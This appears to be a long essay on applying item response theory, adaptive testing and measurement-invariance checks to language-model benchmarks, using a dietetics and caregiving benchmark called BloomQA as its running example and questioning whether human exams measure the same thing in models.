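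Evaluators can't rely on a language model to judge how difficult questions are. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compares models' estimates of difficulty with how hard the questions are for human students. GPT-5's estimates had a correlation of only 0.34 with the student data, lower than the older GPT-4.1's 0.44, and the models' estimates were more similar to each other than to the student data. An evaluator who wants questions at the right level for a set of models needs to measure difficulty from models' answers.

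### Choosing questions at a model's level

A question that a model is almost certain to get right, or almost certain to get wrong, says little about its ability. Item response theory measures how useful a question is by its Fisher information:

*I* = *a*² *P*(1 − *P*)

Here *a* is the question's discrimination and *P* is the model's chance of answering correctly. With *a* = 2, a question exactly at the model's level (*P* = 0.5) has an information value of 1. If the question is two ability units below the model's level, *P* rises to 0.98 and the value falls to 0.07, so it would take about 14 such questions to provide the same information. A test's total information is the sum of its questions' values, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of that total.

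*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) finds that in three safety benchmarks, including one on dangerous biological knowledge, the vast majority of questions provide little information about a typical model, and a small number account for most of the separation between models.

Adaptive testing, long used in exams for people, gives the examinee a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this to language models under the name Fluid Benchmarking. They first used the results of 102 models from a public leaderboard to estimate the difficulty and discrimination (how well a question separates stronger models from weaker ones) of the questions in six benchmarks. They then tested a new model by repeatedly choosing the question that would be most informative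 given the current estimate of the model's ability.

They tried it on six open models at 61 to 94 points during each model's training. To see how well a score reflected a general ability, they used it to predict the model's rank on another benchmark that tests the same ability. The table shows the average error in rank, so lower is better.

| Questions per benchmark | Accuracy, random questions | Estimated ability, random questions | Estimated ability, chosen questions |
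|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Fluid Benchmarking's choice of questions helped a lot in a short test but hardly at all with 500 questions. Its more lasting benefit was steadier scores. With 100 questions, it cut how much scores fluctuated between consecutive training checkpoints by about two-thirds, while estimating ability from random questions cut this by only a tenth. Even with 50 questions, Fluid Benchmarking predicted ranks better and gave steadier scores than accuracy on the full benchmarks.

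The method also mostly avoided MMLU questions with wrong answer keys, because these tend to have low discrimination. A random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 wrong keys on average, compared with 0.01 in a set of 100 chosen by the method.

An adaptive test can stop once it has reached a set precision. On one benchmark, one model needed about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that stops testing when each model is separated from its neighbours in the ranking with 95% confidence. If the budget runs out first, the program can report a tie. It used 2% of the questions, and 99% of the orderings it reported with confidence were correct. But estimating the questions' difficulty also takes resources, so the method yields a net saving only after about 70 model evaluations.

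Adaptive testing therefore makes little sense for BloomQA, which has a small panel and a full test that is cheap to run. It is more useful to a company that tests a new version of its model every week on long, expensive tasks.

Adaptive testing could also hide weaknesses in particular dietary practices, which BloomQA was built to find. A test of 50 questions can't cover all 55 practices, and the program would choose the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones overall, so it would avoid a practice on which the strongest models do badly. Hofmann and colleagues saw a similar problem when they put all six benchmarks on one ability scale. One model, Amber-6.7B, got worse at TruthfulQA during training, but its estimated ability went up because the scale favoured questions that followed the general trend. They therefore gave each benchmark its own scale. For a test like BloomQA,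 the program would also need a quota of questions for each practice.

The question bank also needs new data as models improve. If none of the 102 models answered certain questions correctly, the program can't rank those questions by difficulty, so it can't separate new models that are good enough to reach them. Raw percentages are not comparable between models, because each model gets different questions, chosen so that it will answer roughly half of them correctly. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) similarly warns that the pass rate on the selected questions need not match the rate on the full benchmark.

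### How to report separation

The clearest summary of total scores gives each model's accuracy and the range of ranks it could hold. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) constructs this range by counting how many models are significantly better and how many are significantly worse. For example, among eight models, one that is significantly worse than two others and significantly better than one could rank anywhere from third to seventh. Here are the ranges for BloomQA's diet test, assuming independent questions and using the strict limit for 28 pairs.

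| Model | Diet accuracy | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 66.9% | 1–3 |
| Qwen3-80B | 63.8% | 1–5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.2% | 1–5 |
| GPT-4o | 62.1% | 2–6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.7% | 2–7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.6% | 4–8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.4% | 5–8 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 55.0% | 6–8 |

A clinic could conclude that Kimi-K2 is a good choice and Mixtral a poor one, and choose among the middle models by price. In caregiving, GPT-4o came second, but by the same method its true rank could be anywhere from first to seventh.

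Some evaluators instead draw many random samples from the test questions and record how each model's rank varies. Neuhof and Benjamini found that this fails when models are tied. In their simulations, the resulting ranges contained the true ranks 66% of the time, compared with 98% for the counting method.

Ranks for single practices will usually be too uncertain to publish. Neuhof and Benjamini analysed 15 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, each of which has at least 100 questions. In high school macroeconomics the models fell into distinct groups, but in abstract algebra no model was detectably better than any other. In diet and caregiving, BloomQA has fewer than half as many questions per practice as MMLU has per subject.

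For each practice, the evaluator should report the observed spread beside the spread that the simulation produces by chance, and give the formula for the spread. A practice deserves attention only if its observed spread exceeds the simulated spread in at least 95% of the runs. Even then, about three of the 55 dietary practices would pass by chance, so the evaluator should confirm the result with a second set of scenarios before relying on it. The evaluator should also recalculate the spreads without any model that scores near chance, because one such model can make nearly every practice seem to separate the models.

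## How far a model can be treated as a student

Calling a language model a student can mean that statistical measures such as difficulty and discrimination work on its answers as they do on students' answers, a claim with fairly good support. It can also mean that a model scoring 80% on a dietetics exam knows what a student with the same score knows and could do the same work. That claim has much less support, and for some tests the evidence is against it.

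### Borrowing methods and borrowing tests

Zhuang and colleagues argue for borrowing exam methods because AI systems behave regularly enough to be measured on a common scale. Most language models have the same basic architecture, learn by predicting the next token and may have overlapping training data. The paper cites research that used earlier results to predict performance on new combinations of model and task, and accounted for more than 95% of the variation. It also cites a study that used item statistics to pick 50 of nearly 1,000 items. The ranking of systems on those 50 had a Kendall correlation of 0.9 with the ranking on the full test, so about 95% of pairs of systems were in the same order in both.

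Using exam methods on a model doesn't require it to resemble a person. An ability of 1.6 on a standard item response theory (IRT) scale means 1.6 standard deviations above the average of the models whose answers set the scale, and doesn't show how the model compares with people. Zhuang and colleagues also accept that different items can be hard for models and for people. Their example is deciding whether 9.12 or 9.9 is larger, which is easy for most people but which language models have gotten wrong.

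Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) dispute the claim about meaning in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. A heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may show a number, they write, but the robot has no pulse. Test makers use the answers of a particular group of people to choose items and work out how each one relates to an ability. Even among people, a test doesn't suit every group, and nobody would use the SAT to assess young children.

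The main example is personality. Some researchers have given models a human personality questionnaire and found average scores close to those of people, which run from about 2.9 to 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. But the questionnaire reverses the scoring of some questions, so a model that answers "agree" to everything gets 4 on a question about being outgoing and 2 on one about being quiet. Its average is 3, which is within the human range even though the model needs no personality to get it.

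The two position papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because one defends methods of testing and the other argues against the use of existing tests. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) made this distinction earlier, in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*. They recommend the procedures that psychologists use to define an ability, write items for it and check the result. They warn against assuming that a test made for people is valid for AI, or that the same signs indicate an ability in both. For example, fast thinking is associated with high intelligence in people, but small models usually answer faster than large ones and are not more intelligent.

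BloomQA mostly meets this standard, because its questions are new and its statistics come from models. Its mistake is to base its cutoffs for a meaningful gap on school grades. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that the spreads they compute are not directly comparable with those of human students.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a precise condition for comparing the scores of two groups. A test has *measurement invariance* if examinees of equal ability answer alike whatever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues give the definition that Meredith published in 1993:

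*F*(*X* | ξ = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | ξ = *y*)

Here *X* is the answer to an item, ξ is the ability, *y* is any particular level of it, *g* is the group, and *F* is the probability distribution of the answers. Once we know an examinee's ability, learning the group should tell us nothing more about the answer. In the Rasch model, the condition is that every item has the same difficulty in both groups:

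*b*(item, people) = *b*(item, models)

A weaker version, metric invariance, requires only that each item relates equally strongly to the ability in both groups. That is not enough to compare the groups' average scores, because some items could still be easier for one group.

One group can do better than another on a test without breaking invariance. *Psychometric Alignment* (He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mathematics test taken by native English speakers and by people still learning English. If the learners do worse on every item because they know less mathematics, invariance still holds. But if one problem is so wordy that learners miss it more often than native speakers who are equally good at mathematics, that item breaks invariance, and the learners' scores partly measure their English.

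Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, measured a difference of this kind between people and a model. They took a Korean survey in which 6,245 adults rated how well they could do 14 tasks on a computer or phone without help, and used a Rasch model to estimate each task's difficulty. They then had gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, answer as 1,300 invented people with the same mix of age, education, region and sex.

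Scanning a device for malware was the hardest task for the real adults, and it was about 1.8 logits harder still, relative to the other tasks, for the model's invented people. If a real person is equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring ratings for malware scanning, an invented person at the same skill level choosing between those two ratings would pick the higher one about 14% of the time.

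The study used self-ratings, and a single model answered as all the invented people, so it doesn't show that exam questions break invariance. It does show that a common statistic can miss the problem. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well a test's items agree with one another, was about 0.94 for the model and between 0.94 and 0.97 for the people. Yet the people gave the lowest rating in 14% to 21% of their answers, and the model did so in 0.3% or less. About 14% of the adults gave the lowest rating for all seven computer tasks, but none of the 1,300 invented people did.

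Giving the model more information about the invented people helped only a little. When Song and Hong told it that a person had not used the internet in the past month, it gave the lowest rating for 17% of the computer tasks. Real people who had not used the internet in that time gave the lowest rating for 78%. The model mostly chose the second-lowest rating, "not really".

Comparing items in this way can't detect a change that affects every item equally, because it only finds items that are unusually hard for one group relative to the rest of the test. Suppose that all the dietetics questions were one logit easier for models than for equally competent students, because models can recognise familiar advice that they couldn't apply. The test would overestimate the models' ability by one logit, and every item would look fair. Only evidence from outside the test, such as the quality of the advice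 a model gives, could reveal the error.

### Items that are hard for people and easy for models

If an exam worked the same way for models and people, models should also have trouble with the items that people often miss. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) tested this with 18 open models and 1,053 multiple-choice items. Of these, 549 came from a national assessment of American schoolchildren in reading, history and economics, and 504 came from Cambridge reading exams for learners of English. The aim was to find out whether test makers could try out new items on models instead of on hundreds of pupils.

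For each item, the researchers compared the share of people who answered correctly with the probability that a model gave to the correct option. They asked every question four times, so that each option appeared once in each position, and averaged the results. The larger models put nearly all their probability on one option, so the researchers raised the temperature until each model's spread of answers was as close as possible to the human one. They tuned the temperature on the same items they used for the comparison, so the results are a best case.

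The correlations were highest on the Cambridge items for lower-intermediate learners, from 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model. Even a correlation of 0.56 accounts for only 31% of the variation in difficulty. In the American tests, the correlations were mostly weaker and varied considerably between school grades. Bigger models did no better than small ones.

A second analysis compared the models with the answers that IRT predicts for an average pupil. In fourth-grade history, some models had negative correlations, meaning they were more confident on the questions that nine- and ten-year-olds found harder. Noise in the human data can't explain this, because the pupils' real results correlated with the same predictions at close to 1.

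The models didn't make the same mistakes as the pupils either. Säuberli and colleagues compared them with a baseline that gave every wrong option the same probability. Only a few very large models matched the human answers significantly better than this baseline, and only on one of the Cambridge sets. When distractors are based on typical human errors, as in the Russian teaching test, an option that misleads half a class may not mislead a model at all, and the item will then be easier for models than its author intended.

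The study compares one model's confidence with the difficulty of an item for a whole population. He-Yueya and colleagues made a closer comparison, between the difficulty of questions for a group of models and for a group of pupils. The two sets of difficulties agreed poorly on 50 mathematics questions that 150 pupils, mostly aged 11 or 12, had answered on an educational website. Smaller models tended to resemble the pupils more than larger ones did. The models are from 2024 or earlier, but I do not expect stronger ones to resemble the pupils more.

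He-Yueya and colleagues also show why total scores can't reveal such a mismatch. They shuffled each pupil's right and wrong answers among the questions. Every pupil kept the same total, so the distribution of scores didn't change. But the question difficulties in the shuffled data had a correlation of only 0.07 with the real ones.

These results, like NIST's finding that experts' difficulty labels did not match difficulty for models, are a reason not to rate a model by its rank among human examinees. The model's correct answers are still correct, and a client benefits from its sound advice on alcohol whether or not students find the same question hard.

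### Models that make the same mistakes

Most of the statistics in this field assume that examinees answer independently once their ability and the item's difficulty are accounted for. Pupils who copy from each other break this assumption. Models can break it without copying, because many of them have learned from the same web pages. If a popular page gives the wrong limit for alcohol, a whole panel of models may choose the same wrong option.

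Overlapping training data is one of the reasons that Zhuang and colleagues give for expecting models to fit a common scale. It is also a reason to trust the item statistics less. If *n* models' answers to an item still have a correlation of ρ after allowing for ability and difficulty, they are worth only this many independent models:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2 between models, BloomQA's eight models count as 3.3 independent ones, and 100 models would count as 4.8. The total can't exceed five, however many models are added. IRT needs large panels, but a large panel isn't enough unless its models are reasonably different.

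If an item's difficulty is estimated from models trained on today's web, the estimate partly reflects mistakes that come from the web. That is appropriate when the evaluator wants to know about such models, but the estimate would be poor for a model trained on other data, such as one that a hospital built from its own records. Sühr and colleagues list the choice of population among the field's unsolved problems. They note that one public leaderboard had about 4,500 models, but many were adaptations of a few originals.

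A model may also have seen an exam item before. A model taking a dietetics exam can legitimately have read the dietary guidelines, just as a student can have read the textbook, but it should not have read the exam itself. To detect this, Zhuang and colleagues suggest looking for models that get hard items right and easier ones wrong, and for items with an unusually high floor (the chance that a very weak model picks the correct answer). They confirmed in a controlled experiment on three benchmarks that the floor rises when items leak. But if every model in the panel has seen an item, the item will just look easy.

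### Invariance between models and between languages

Measurement invariance can fail among models too. BIG-Bench Hard has 250 puzzles about who is telling the truth, of which 122 have the answer "Yes" and 128 have the answer "No". Luo and colleagues found that a model called BgGPT got every "Yes" puzzle right and every "No" puzzle wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Presumably each model gave the same answer every time. Their total scores of 49% and 51% make them look equally able, even though every puzzle that one model got right, the other got wrong.

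In a less extreme case, a version of Microsoft's small Phi-3 model answered 3,253 of 5,761 questions correctly, and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 3,239. Exactly one of the two models was right on 2,158 questions, more than a third of the test.

Luo and colleagues estimated how much each model's score depended on doing better or worse on questions with particular correct answers. Removing this effect moved the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th among 1,348 models and the Phi model from 396th to 814th, which shows that a rank can depend heavily on something other than the subject of the test. The new ranking is not necessarily more accurate. In a separate experiment with 17 models, the ranking's correlation with one based on scoring the full text of the options fell from 0.98 to 0.88 after a similar correction for answer letters.

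Giving a test in another language can also change it unintentionally. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 models the same questions in several languages. They used the items whose difficulty rank changed least as a fixed reference, to account for some languages being harder for models overall. They then looked for items whose difficulty changed relative to English.

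| Benchmark | Languages compared with English | Items with a significant change | Average change in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 10 | 48.3% | 1.14 logits |
| Global MMLU (academic subjects) | 6 | 31.8% | 1.50 logits |

In Swahili, 69% of the Global MMLU items changed. A bad translation could cause this, and so could a model that can retrieve a fact only in English.

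Rankings of models were much more consistent across languages than the difficulty of single items. Dhar and colleagues used a Rasch model fitted in one language to choose the most informative half of the items, then compared the resulting ranking with the ranking from the full test in another language. The typical correlation was 0.95 in mathematics and 0.88 for Global MMLU. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones may be more consistent across languages. Even so, a clinic with Spanish-speaking clients should test in Spanish before it relies on a score for a single practice.

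### Teaching the student

A teacher can check an exam by giving pupils a course and seeing whether their scores go up. Chen and colleagues checked BloomQA in a similar way by training three small models on its invented conversations. The table shows accuracy before and after training, averaged over the four Bloom levels.

| Model | Teaching | Diet | Caregiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.2% → 18.5% | 15.9% → 17.6% | 29.4% → 35.1% |
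| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.8% → 67.1% | 54.1% → 56.2% | 63.5% → 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 62.0% → 69.0% | 56.1% → 57.1% | 62.8% → 66.9% |

All nine averages rose, so the training probably had some effect, but most of the gains are small. Qwen2.5-7B's gain of 0.3 points in teaching could easily be luck, because the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Qwen2.5-14B's gain of 7.0 points is unlikely to be luck, even if the four versions of each scenario always produced the same result.

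Qwen2.5-14B gained more from training than Qwen2.5-7B, but its starting score was oddly low for the larger model of the same family. In teaching, it scored almost five points below Qwen2.5-7B before training and two points above it afterwards. Something other than a lack of knowledge, such as replies that the marking program couldn't read, may have lowered its first score, and training may have fixed that problem without adding much knowledge of teaching.

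Part of the gain may also come from scenarios that appear in both the training conversations and the test, since the paper describes no step to prevent this overlap. For teaching, there were 5,000 scenarios and 4,987 conversations, so if no scenario had two conversations, at least 587 of the 600 test scenarios had one. The model that wrote the conversations was also given the practice that each scenario violates, so the invented expert's advice would have pointed toward the right answer.

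An evaluator could find out what the training taught by testing three groups of questions:

- new scenarios about practices that the training covered
- scenarios about practices that the training left out entirely
- scenarios from a different field

A gain only on new scenarios about covered practices would be good evidence that the model had learned those practices. If scores rose equally in all three groups, the model would more likely have learned to handle this kind of question.

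Training models on different subjects can also distort comparisons between them. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. A ten-point improvement in law therefore raises a model's total almost six times as much as a ten-point improvement in chemistry, but this does not imply a proportionally larger gain in intelligence.

### Whether exam scores predict work

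People trust professional exams partly because those who pass usually have other knowledge and skills that the exams don't test. A law graduate who passes the bar exam will almost certainly know not to invent court cases, so the exam doesn't need to check for this. A model that passes may still invent them. Sühr and colleagues contrast GPT-4's widely publicized bar exam results with a case in Wyoming, where a federal judge sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had made up.

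Chen and colleagues had 41 university instructors each talk to GPT-4o-mini and a Llama model trained on the BloomQA conversations, without knowing which was which. The instructors all began with the same prompt and continued until they had dealt with their questions about teaching. On average, 63.5% of the content in the trained model's conversations belonged to a topic marked by words such as "class", "discussions" and "retrieval", compared with 3.4% for GPT-4o-mini. Chen and colleagues describe this as deeper discussion of concrete classroom practice.

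The trained model talked about these practices more, as expected, because its training conversations came from a book about them. The published analysis covers the topics and emotional tone of the conversations, but not whether the advice was right or whether anyone's teaching improved. The paper describes the trained model as a 14-billion-parameter Llama, but no such model appears in its exam results, so the study can't show whether a higher exam score goes with better conversations.

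An exam can still be a good guide to large differences between models, since a model that scores far below the others would probably also do worse at the work. But someone choosing a model is usually comparing a few close competitors, and two with equal scores could still differ a good deal on the job.

Scores on human attitude tests can be a misleading guide to how a model behaves. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then had them write reference letters for men and women, suggest neighbourhoods to black and white house-hunters, and give advice on moral dilemmas. The questionnaire scores did not match the behaviour. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so the models with worse scores tended to show less bias in the tasks.

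The questionnaires correlated with one another as psychological theory predicts, but that agreement did not guarantee that any of them predicted behaviour. A knowledge exam is closer to the work of advising than an attitude questionnaire, because choosing the right practice is part of giving good advice. But a dietitian also has to ask what the client eats, and BloomQA supplies that information in every scenario, so it does not test whether a model would ask.

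### A test made only for models

A defender of exam methods can give up the comparison with people. If evaluators estimate difficulty from models' answers, compare models only with other models, and never describe a score as a student's, then it doesn't matter that pupils and models find different questions hard. I think this answers most of the objections to using human tests on models.

Sühr and colleagues agree that benchmarks can rank models reliably, and cite research in which models kept the same ranking on remade versions of two image tests even though their accuracies changed. They add that such rankings are stable only when the models have trained on the same data, which is not true of competing commercial language models.

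A test made for models still has to work in the same way for all of them. An evaluator could estimate each practice's difficulty separately for two groups, such as open and commercial models, and look for practices that are much harder for one group. Eight models are too few to split, but several dozen would allow a rough check. The evaluator would have to repeat the check as new models appear, because difficulties estimated from the models of 2024 may not hold for those of 2026. The Bloom levels, whose order is doubtful even for people, would need separate evidence.

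The test also has to predict something other than scores on other tests. Wang and colleagues hope that if a model did very well on the abilities a medical assistant needs, such as communication and clinical reasoning, evaluators could confidently predict how it would do in the job without testing it on specific tasks. That depends on having measured the right abilities. A high correlation with existing benchmarks wouldn't show this because, as Sühr and colleagues point out, all the tests might mainly reflect how much computing power went into training.

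For BloomQA's diet test, dietitians could grade the models' replies to real clients' questions without knowing which model wrote which reply. With the eight models of the main panel, the correlation between exam scores and grades would have to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so the study would need more models. It should also test whether a model's score on a single practice, such as alcohol, predicts the quality of its advice on that practice better than its total score does. If so, a clinic would have a good reason to look at the separate scores.
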